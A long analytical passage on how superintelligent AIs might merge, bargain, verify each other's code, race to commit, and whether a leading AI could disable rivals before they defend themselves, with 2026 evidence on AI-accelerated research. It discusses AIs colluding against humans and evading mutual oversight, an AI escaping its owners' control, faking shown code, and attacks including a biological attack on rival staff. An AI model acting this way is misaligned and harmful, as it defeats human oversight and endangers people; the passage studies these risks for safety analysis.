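The other solution is a merger. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but they have to get the managers and staff of a larger company to serve the owners' interests. Two AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a third AI that wanted exactly what they had agreed on. It would maximise a weighted average of their goals,

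U = w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses how much A's goals count. A and B would then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would have to check the successor only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

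Minds that couldn't merge might still rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. Dai noticed that this process could stop at two groups instead of producing a singleton, because the last two would have no third party to trust.

Two months later, Dai found cases in which AIs would refuse a merger of this kind. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008), one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe to become paperclips, another wants at least 60 per cent to become staples, and neither gets anything from a smaller share. If the merged successor weighted the two goals equally, and had a 91 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target or a 90 per cent chance of reaching the staple target, pursuing paperclips would have an expected utility of 0.455, and tossing a coin between the goals would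 have 0.4525. The successor would therefore always pursue paperclips, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, would refuse to merge. It would agree to a successor that tossed the coin, but standard decision theory counts such an agent as irrational. The AIs could perhaps avoid this problem by tossing the coin during construction and giving the successor only the winning goal, provided that the loser couldn't back out.

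Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. Dai imagines two AIs that find a locked safe and have to pay a dollar for each combination they try. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because a 90 per cent chance of getting the contents is worth 2.7 to it, more than the dollar. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, worth only 1.35, and would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would regard that as a mistake and refuse to merge.

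These cases rule out a simple weighted average, but not successors of other designs. There is also a practical difficulty: today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, and nobody knows how to find a neat utility function inside one and combine it with another network's. Two such systems could still try to build a successor whose values were a compromise, but they would have to negotiate over something much less exact than w.

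### Agents that can read each other's code

Agents might also keep their agreements without an enforcer or a merger, if each can see in advance what the other will do. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with A's first:

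| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If they play only once and can't see each other's plans, both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so Tennenholtz calls the pair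 a program equilibrium. To cooperate, the players don't need to meet again, care about their reputations or have anyone to punish them.

Tennenholtz also proved that this method can support any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents, including some very uneven bargains. In the game above, each player can guarantee itself 1. The agreed program could make B always cooperate and A cooperate only 60 per cent of the time, with both defecting if the texts differ. A then gets 2.4 on average and B gets 1.2. B has no reason to submit anything else, because it would get at most 1. Reading each other's code can therefore help agents enforce a bargain, but they still need some other way to choose one.

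The identity test is also fragile. If one programmer adds a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Independent designers, let alone rival superintelligences, are very unlikely to write identical code.

Critch showed that programs can cooperate without having identical code. His program looks for a mathematical proof, no longer than some limit k, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although it may seem that both would find no proof and defect. Critch writes that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question without a hint, himself included, got it wrong at first.

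The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system usually can't prove that conditional, but it can for the statement "both programs cooperate". If that statement had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both programs cooperate, and the programs find this proof and cooperate.

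*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already used this logic to get cooperation between agents with different code, but those agents needed unlimited computing power. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which ordinary programs could use. Under some technical conditions, any two programs, even in different programming languages, will cooperate if each is built to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, neither will cooperate with a program that defects.

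Good intentions don't guarantee the same result. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines a program that seems friendlier because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other when k is large. Löb's theorem applies as before, but the self-fulfilling prediction is now "both programs defect". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when the friendlier program meets the more cautious one, at least for the proof system it specifies. The friendlier program cooperates and the cautious one defects. Superintelligences would presumably know these theorems, but the results make it unsafe to assume that two agents that prefer peace will choose rules that lead to it.

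### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

In these games, a computer runs the programs that the players submit, but a superintelligence could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the possible outcomes of stable play, leaving aside random choice between programs, are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would defect. Testing the rival's program on sample situations doesn't solve the problem if the program can tell a test from a real situation.

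Perfect verification isn't always necessary. Let d be the chance of catching a rival that has swapped its program, in which case both sides defect. In the game above, a cheat gets 3 if nobody notices and 1 if it is caught, so it does better to be honest, and get 2, whenever d is above one half. If the reward for undetected cheating is T instead of 3, honesty pays only when

d > (T − 2) / (T − 1)

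When T is 101, d must be above 99 per cent. An agent that could take over the world by cheating once would have a very high T, so superintelligences would need almost perfect checks where defence was weakest.

A merger might reduce this problem. The two agents could build a successor together on new hardware, read every line of its code before loading it, and only then hand over their assets. Either could still hide a copy of itself with some resources, but the successor would hold nearly everything else, so the copy would be in a poor position to attack it. The danger would be greatest during the handover, while one agent had given up more than the other.

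### Fair shares and the race to commit

Even with perfect verification, the agents would have to agree on a division. They might both want a fair one and still disagree about what is fair, since economists have several well-known definitions. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing a stock of size 1 and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is its share, and B's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A about 67 per cent, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A about 62 per cent and B about 38. If A insists on the first and B on the second, their demands add up to about 105 per cent of the stock, although each is asking only for its fair share under one of the definitions.

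Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) uses two bargaining solutions to show how a war might start. Two AIs think for a while about game theory, then alter themselves so that they will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet many years later, neither can back down.

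Superintelligences might rush to commit themselves because committing first can give an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Kokotajlo argues that agents that look only at the consequences of their actions will threaten others when they expect them to give in, and will themselves give in to threats they believe. Each therefore wants to commit itself before it learns of the other's commitment. All of them would be better off thinking longer first, but each has a reason to hurry, and if two commit without knowing of each other's commitment, neither may be able to back down.

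One objection is that a superintelligence would be too clever to fall into this trap. Kokotajlo replies that the agent is under pressure to commit early, before it has become so clever, and that an early decision might bind it later. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI might only have to alter its code. He isn't certain, however, that the problem is a big one.

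A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that an agent could avoid being coerced by not simulating its rival before committing itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left the more modest hope that a well-designed rule could prevent disaster when two commitments overlap slightly.

The 105 per cent case shows how such a rule might work. When B demands 38 per cent, A could commit to accepting with probability 0.93 instead of always refusing. B's expected utility would then be 0.93 × 0.618, or about 0.575, slightly less than the 0.577 it would get by accepting A's figure. B would gain nothing by holding out, and if it did, the chance of a breakdown would be 7 per cent instead of 100. The rule works only if A adopts it before either side has committed to something harsher. It also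 becomes much less useful when the two sides' ideas of fairness are far apart, because A would then have to refuse much more often.

### Whether people would be included

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences would make agreements with one another and leave people out. People can't verify what a superintelligence will do, and they have no code that a superintelligence could read to verify what they will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise observes that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. A superintelligence might still predict quite well whether people would keep a promise, but it would have little reason to want the promise if they had nothing it needed.

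The transparency that helps AIs avoid war with one another could also help them act together against people. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation partly because collusion would defeat the purpose of having AIs check one another. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, they found that more transparency led to more cooperation, both in the outcomes that were stable and in the behavior that spread through a population of programs. They suggest that people should control how much AI agents can learn about one another.

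Rivals have made agreements at the expense of weaker parties before. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa even though they distrusted one another. No African state had a seat, and the agreement gave the people who lived there no protection.

Hanson makes the contrary case in *Prefer Law To Values*, which Dai quotes in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson compares people in a world of far more capable machines to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills, so they mainly want the inhabitants to respect their property. If the machines applied the same law to people as to one another, people could live comfortably on what they already owned. Hanson therefore wants to keep present laws and institutions in the age of AI.

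Dai replies that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same law that protects people. He adds that most of the universe's potential might go to waste even if many people enjoyed a comfortable retirement. His main argument seems right for a complete merger, since a single agent doesn't need property rights against itself. It is weaker if the agents settle by treaty, because they would remain separate owners and need rules about who owned what.

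Human owners would have some allies under such rules. If the stronger agents could take the weakest owner's property, the next weakest would have reason to worry that it would be next, and might defend everyone's rights for its own sake. But the machines could agree to protect only one another's property, much as the powers did in Berlin. That agreement would be quite secure if they could verify one another's promises but not anyone else's.

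People might have more to bargain with early on, while they still owned the power stations, factories and land that the machines needed. They could ask to be included in the settlement in return for access to these, but the agreement may not last once people lose that advantage. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AIs, which might give the machines a reason to uphold the law that protects people.

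People could also try to become easier to verify. Critch and colleagues apply their results to human institutions as well as software. They imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and that both follow a rule of cooperating once they know the other will. A signed record of the inspections could then be enough to start cooperation, without a contract or anyone to enforce it. A government that wanted to deal with superintelligences might open itself to inspection in the same way, but its officials could still change their minds or be voted out.

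People would probably need an AI of their own to check the other side. That AI might also negotiate for them, but Dai points out that their control over it would weaken its bargaining position. If people can shut their AI down or change its goals, it apparently couldn't merge with an AI that they can't control in the same way. Rival AIs would have little reason to accept a promise that people could cancel. To be a full party to the settlement, the AI might have to escape its owners' control, and they would then have to rely entirely on its goals being right.

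People might do well without taking part in the negotiations if one of the parties cared about them. Suppose the agents merge into a single successor, and those that care about people get a tenth of the weight in its goals. They value resources used for people in proportion to the square root of the share used, while the agents with the other nine-tenths of the weight value resources linearly. The successor would then do best by using about 0.3 per cent of all resources for people. That share of the sun's output would be about sixty billion times as much energy as people now use. The exact share depends on the assumptions, but even a much smaller one would be ample.

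If an agent cares about people, its rivals might also try to get concessions from it by credibly threatening to harm people. The same threat would be pointless against an agent that cared only about paperclips. Kokotajlo worries that people might build an AI with the right values, find that it gets into all sorts of fights with agents that have other values, and wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

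## Whether a lead widens and can be used before rivals can defend themselves

Superintelligences have a reason to bargain only while each could still do serious damage to the others in a fight. With a long enough head start, the first might disarm the rest before they could fight back. That depends on whether the gap between first and second widens or narrows as both improve, and on whether the first can attack before the second can defend itself.

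### How one lag can produce very different leads

Let x stand for an agent's capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

dx/dt = r · x^p

where r is a constant and p expresses how strongly an agent's present capability helps it improve further. Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge has the same form. Suppose also that a rival repeats the leader's path exactly, three months later.

| Type of growth | Moment | Leader's capability divided by rival's |
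|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, starting near zero | after 1 year | 1.8 |
| p = 0.5, starting near zero | after 10 years | 1.05 |
| p = 1, doubling every four months | any time | 1.7 |
| p = 1, doubling every month | any time | 8 |
| p = 2 | 1 year before the curve becomes vertical | 1.25 |
| p = 2 | 1 month before | 4 |
| p = 2 | 1 week before | 14 |

When p is 1, the ratio stays constant at 2^(lag / doubling time). A three-month lead is modest if capability doubles every four months and large if it doubles every month.

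When p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1, so the rival almost catches up in proportion. The absolute difference still grows, in this example by a factor of about eleven between the first year and the tenth. Whether the ratio or the difference matters depends on the kind of contest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that in some of economists' models of conflict, the chance of victory depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, and in others on the difference.

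When p is above 1, the ratio starts small and then grows explosively. But real growth can't continue to infinity, and if the leader stops at a physical limit, the rival reaches the same limit three months later. Even this lead is therefore temporary, unless the leader uses it to stop the rival from catching up.

The value of p also depends on what x measures. An AI's algorithms might improve exponentially while its test scores rise by the same few points each year. For a conflict between superintelligences, x should measure whatever decides who wins, but nobody has a good measure of that.

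### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced all others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts ("foom" is slang for this rapid self-improvement).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the best ones for itself and uses them to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools do improve one another, but said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

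Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

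Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its further work or changes its own structure, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea, and that he saw no reason why AIs should build on their earlier successes more than teams of people with tools do.

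Engelbart's p in the growth equation was low because his tools were a small part of what his team needed to make progress. Doubling the quality of a text editor doesn't double how fast its users have ideas. An AI that did all the research on its successor would be a much larger part of what progress required. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about AI that assists researchers, but much weaker evidence about AI that replaces them.

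Hanson also listed factors that affect the lag, or how far the best of several competitors gets ahead of the rest. The lag tends to be large when earlier wins help with later ones or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be small when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy inputs from one another. The one form of life that survives on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

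Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some of his own. Projects with different values are less likely to share what they learn than scientists in the same field. Some resources also can't be shared. For example, an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet can then defend them against other AIs.

Sandberg had combined the two issues ten years earlier, in the 1998 exchange, arguing that differences between groups grow when technical change is cumulative and faster than the spread of knowledge. Faster progress therefore widens a lead only if imitation doesn't speed up as much. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the rival is three months behind, so the leader is 1.7 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lag stays the same, the leader becomes 8 times as capable. But if knowledge also spreads four times as fast, the lag falls to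 about three weeks and the ratio stays at 1.7.

He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field, because it would lack the specialists. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. AI weakens this objection because a company can now run thousands of artificial specialists at once, though it would still need other people's chips and power stations.

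Millidge doubts that returns to self-improvement are high enough for one project to pull far ahead of the others. Language models improve by steady amounts only if developers keep doubling the resources they put into training, and algorithms seem to have improved at a roughly constant rate even as the field grew rapidly. Both facts suggest that p is below 1. He mentions one counterexample, computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades without, as far as he knows, a matching growth in effort. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that steady progress in semiconductors, as in agriculture, has required ever more researchers. If that research is right, Millidge's case for diminishing returns is stronger than he thought.

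He also argues that capability has to double in much less time than the lead lasts, or the leader will be only a few improvements ahead. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a project with a three-month lead could train at most one successor before its rival reached the same point. This limit would disappear if an AI could learn as people do, without anyone training a new model from scratch. The ordinary software around a model can also change much faster than the model itself, although nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

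### Evidence of self-improvement in 2026

Cunningham and his colleagues give the most precise criterion, which is whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", and it corresponds to a p above 1.

In their basic model, AI affects progress in two ways. Better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, so that it can do more of the research. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another:

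p = a + b · c

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery, b is their effect on AI's capability, and c is the effect of that capability on the rate of discovery. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, then p is 0.8, and progress slows down unless outside inputs grow. For p to reach 1, AI's contribution to research would have to increase by half. So AI could speed up its own development a great deal without causing an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. No explosion would follow if discoveries got harder faster than the machines got better.

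Their rough estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 per cent. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for gains of 15 per cent. They stress that the data are poor, and that AI could cross the threshold soon because the figure has been rising. The figure could also fall back if data, human judgement or computing power for experiments ran short. Even a temporary period above the threshold could matter for competition if it came while one project was ahead.

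*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one for epidemics. It compares how strongly improvements in AI feed back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. Fast progress alone doesn't show that AI has passed this threshold, because progress can also be rapid below it if companies keep adding people and computers. AI could also pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be growing while cases are still rare.

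The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

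The 26 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. If that share had taken no time at all and the rest had gone at its old speed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI collaborated on most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

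Estimates of how much AI speeds up research changed within a few months. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagreed. He started from Anthropic's figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of its research pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2x and a higher figure considered plausible.

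METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company and concluded, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public statement in August understated what was happening.

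This is a real change from the summer's evidence, but it doesn't show that p is above 1. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Compute may still have been growing at the old rate, in which case the acceleration may not be self-sustaining in Cunningham's sense. Outsiders also can't check the result properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

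Another of METR's findings suggests that something still holds research back. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right and progress only doubled, each doubling of their productivity sped up progress by about a fifth. The staff may well have overestimated their productivity, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

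How far rivals fall behind depends on whether they accelerate too. Suppose Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor and then doubled its pace for a year while the competitor kept its old one. At the end of the year, the competitor would need 15 months to catch up at its old pace. If both had doubled their pace, the competitor would need only six weeks to cover the original gap. Bot Mutiny gives an acceleration of only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR also suggested that its measurements may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

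### From a lag between products to a lag between superintelligences

The release dates of AI models can misstate the lag between developers and even reverse their order. Suppose that company A finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while company B finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in May. B would appear to the public to be two months ahead, although A finished three months earlier.

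This case is plausible. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that these accounted for much of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models rule out that reading. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its assessment can't show what unreleased models other companies have.

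Secrecy could also make the lag between superintelligences longer than the lag between products. Competitors can copy the features of a product on sale and train their own models on its answers, but they would have much less to copy from a superintelligence that its makers never released. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup in AI development might hand others a road map. But a stolen copy of the finished program could cut a lag of a year to days.

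Progress toward superintelligence may also come in unpredictable jumps. If it does, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe, a long time could pass between the first project to make the crucial jump and the second, even if they had been weeks apart until then. More projects would tend to shorten the gap, because some would be at capability levels in between. The tests that companies use to compare their products measure well-specified tasks, so the results may be a poor guide to which agent would win a fight.

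### The lag-attack-defence model

A lead is useful for conquest only if there is time to use it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this idea into a model of two agents in which four lengths of time decide the outcome:

- **Takeoff time**, from an agent's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time**, between the start of the first agent's takeoff and the start of the second's.
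- **Attack time**, which an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time**, which an agent needs after takeoff to prepare a defence.

An attack permanently disables a rival that has not finished its defence and does nothing to one that has. The leader can attack at the earliest after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The rival is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff takes equally long for both, so it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The leader wins if

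attack time < lag time + defence time

Because the rival lags behind the leader, it can lose even if defence is quicker than attack. With no lag, it survives only if it can defend itself faster than the leader can attack.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | The leader wins |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | The rival defends in time |
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 30 | The leader wins |
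| 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 15.3 | The leader wins |

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of working with guesses. The simpler one depends only on which of the three times is longest. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months and attack and defence times of days might give those cases a combined probability of 92 per cent. The simpler method can't settle the remaining 8 per cent, where the attack takes longest. The leader can still win some of those cases, so 92 per cent is a lower bound on its chance of winning. In the table's third row, for example, an attack takes 25 days, but the lag and defence time add up to 30, so the leader wins with five days to spare.

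The other method gives each time a normal distribution, a bell curve around an average. The first two rows of the table show the averages for two examples. In the first, the standard deviation is 3 for the lag and 1 for the other two times, and the leader is almost certain to win. In the second, the standard deviation is 3 for the lag and the attack and 1 for the defence, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.003.

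These examples illustrate the calculation, but the confidence in their results comes from the small standard deviations. If the standard deviations in the second case were 5 for the lag and 10 for the attack, the leader's chance would be about 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Anyone forecasting how long a superintelligence would need to plan an attack should be at least that uncertain.

The table's last row is the same as the second, except that both agents attack and defend ten times as fast. The lag stays at 15 days because it depends on when people built the two agents. The leader now wins easily, whereas the rival was safe in the second row. Greater speed therefore helps the leader whenever attack takes longer than defence, unless it shortens the lag as well.

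### What the cancelled takeoff time leaves out

The result that takeoff time doesn't matter is surprising, because Bostrom's case for a single winner relies on the shape of the takeoff. He imagines two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began to drive most of its own improvement.

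In the model, a completed defence stops every attack, however capable the attacker has become, so a widening lead makes no difference once the rival has defended itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if the chance of success depended on the two agents' relative capability. Bostrom's assumption seems more realistic for most kinds of conflict, because a defence that would stop an equal may not stop an agent eight times as capable. The growth equation therefore probably affects the outcome even when the rival has had time to prepare.

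Takeoff times might also differ. An agent that copied the leader's methods could complete its takeoff faster, which would have the same effect as a shorter lag. An agent whose makers took more care over alignment might take longer. The delay would give its rival more time to prepare a defence if the cautiously built agent were ahead, and would put that agent in more danger if it were behind.

### Whether the leader would attack

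The simple model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each agent choose the action with the highest expected utility. The leader now attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds

(value of not attacking − value of failing) / (value of winning − value of failing)

Suppose a leading agent values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of winning is above about 17 per cent. If the rival's retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −150, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than restraint, any chance of winning would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think people would be safer with many agents, therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker and building agents that gain less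 from total victory.

They expect the rival to prepare a defence almost whatever it believes, because defending itself takes few resources compared with what it could lose. The rival is unlikely to attack first, because it would be undefended while it planned, and its attack would work only if its lag plus the attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time.

Their conclusion that the leader would seldom choose to defend is less convincing. They reason that attacking risks little because the leader faces a hostile rival after either a failed attack or a successful defence. But a rival that has just survived an attack has a much stronger reason to strike than one that was never attacked. The model has only one round, so it can represent retaliation only by lowering the value assigned to a failed attack.

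An agent might also not know whether it is ahead. Suppose it would have a 92 per cent chance of winning if it were ahead and almost none if it were behind. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its chance of winning is about 46 per cent. That justifies an attack if failure would do it little harm, but not if it needs at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Secrecy about unreleased models might therefore make a surprise attack less likely, even though it makes AI development harder for the public to check.

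With more than two agents, the leader has to complete its attack before any rival completes its defence. If the attack takes 25 days, each rival's defence takes 10, and the rivals are 10, 20 and 30 days behind, the leader can disable the last two but not the first, whose defence is ready on day 20. One close competitor is enough to prevent a single winner, however far behind the others are.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein largely keep four other assumptions: outcomes are certain, there is only one round, each side decides without knowing the other's choice, and the sides cannot bargain. Allowing bargaining could change the result most, because a leader with much to gain from trade might spare a rival it could disable.

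### Whether attack is easier than defence in cyberspace

The most obvious way to attack another AI quickly is through its computers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that attackers have the advantage there when both sides invest little, but that the advantage may shift to defenders as both invest more. They take the idea of this shift from a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on how the offence-defence balance changes with the resources on both sides.

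This is because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side finds a single flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones and the attacker gets in, but if each finds nearly all of them, the attacker will probably have nothing left to use. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

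| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Superintelligences might search so thoroughly that even an enormous difference in skill could matter little. For example, if a system had 100 flaws and the defender had independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of repairing each one, an attacker that knew all 100 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any unrepaired.

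That would help a rival trailing by a few months, but the calculation assumes a fixed list of flaws that both sides can recognise. A more capable attacker might discover a kind of flaw that the defender had never considered. New software also brings new flaws, and self-improving agents would presumably rewrite their software often. A defender that changed its code every day could stay near the middle of the table no matter how good it was at finding flaws.

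The paper on the lag-attack-defence model leans towards expecting attack to be quicker, but notes that Rebecca Slayton, who studies cybersecurity, is more sceptical. Millidge thinks defence generally has the advantage, particularly once AI security engineers are working for the defenders, but he also suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at breaking into systems. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacks by AI agents in 2026, which show that AI can attack real systems but not how well a prepared superintelligence could resist. Breaking into a system is also not enough for the permanent defeat that the model requires, since a rival might have copies elsewhere.

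Defenders can start earlier than the simple model assumes, because people and weaker AI systems can find and repair flaws before either superintelligence exists. In the case with a lag of 20 days, an attack time of 25 and a defence time of 10, the rival's defences are ready five days too late. If its makers had already done six days' worth of the defensive work, they would be ready one day before the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour automated repair of this kind partly because it would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to overpower people.

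If a cyberattack failed, the leader would have to use slower methods. Millidge thinks the leader might manage a biological attack on the people who run a rival project in weeks or months, although the defenders would have nearly equal AI and, unlike the attacker, wouldn't need to work in secret. Winning enough political power to ban the rival, or earning enough money to buy up the computers the rival needs, would probably take even longer. Elections are years apart, so a leader with a lead of months would probably run out of time.

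## Why fast shifts in power make agreements fail

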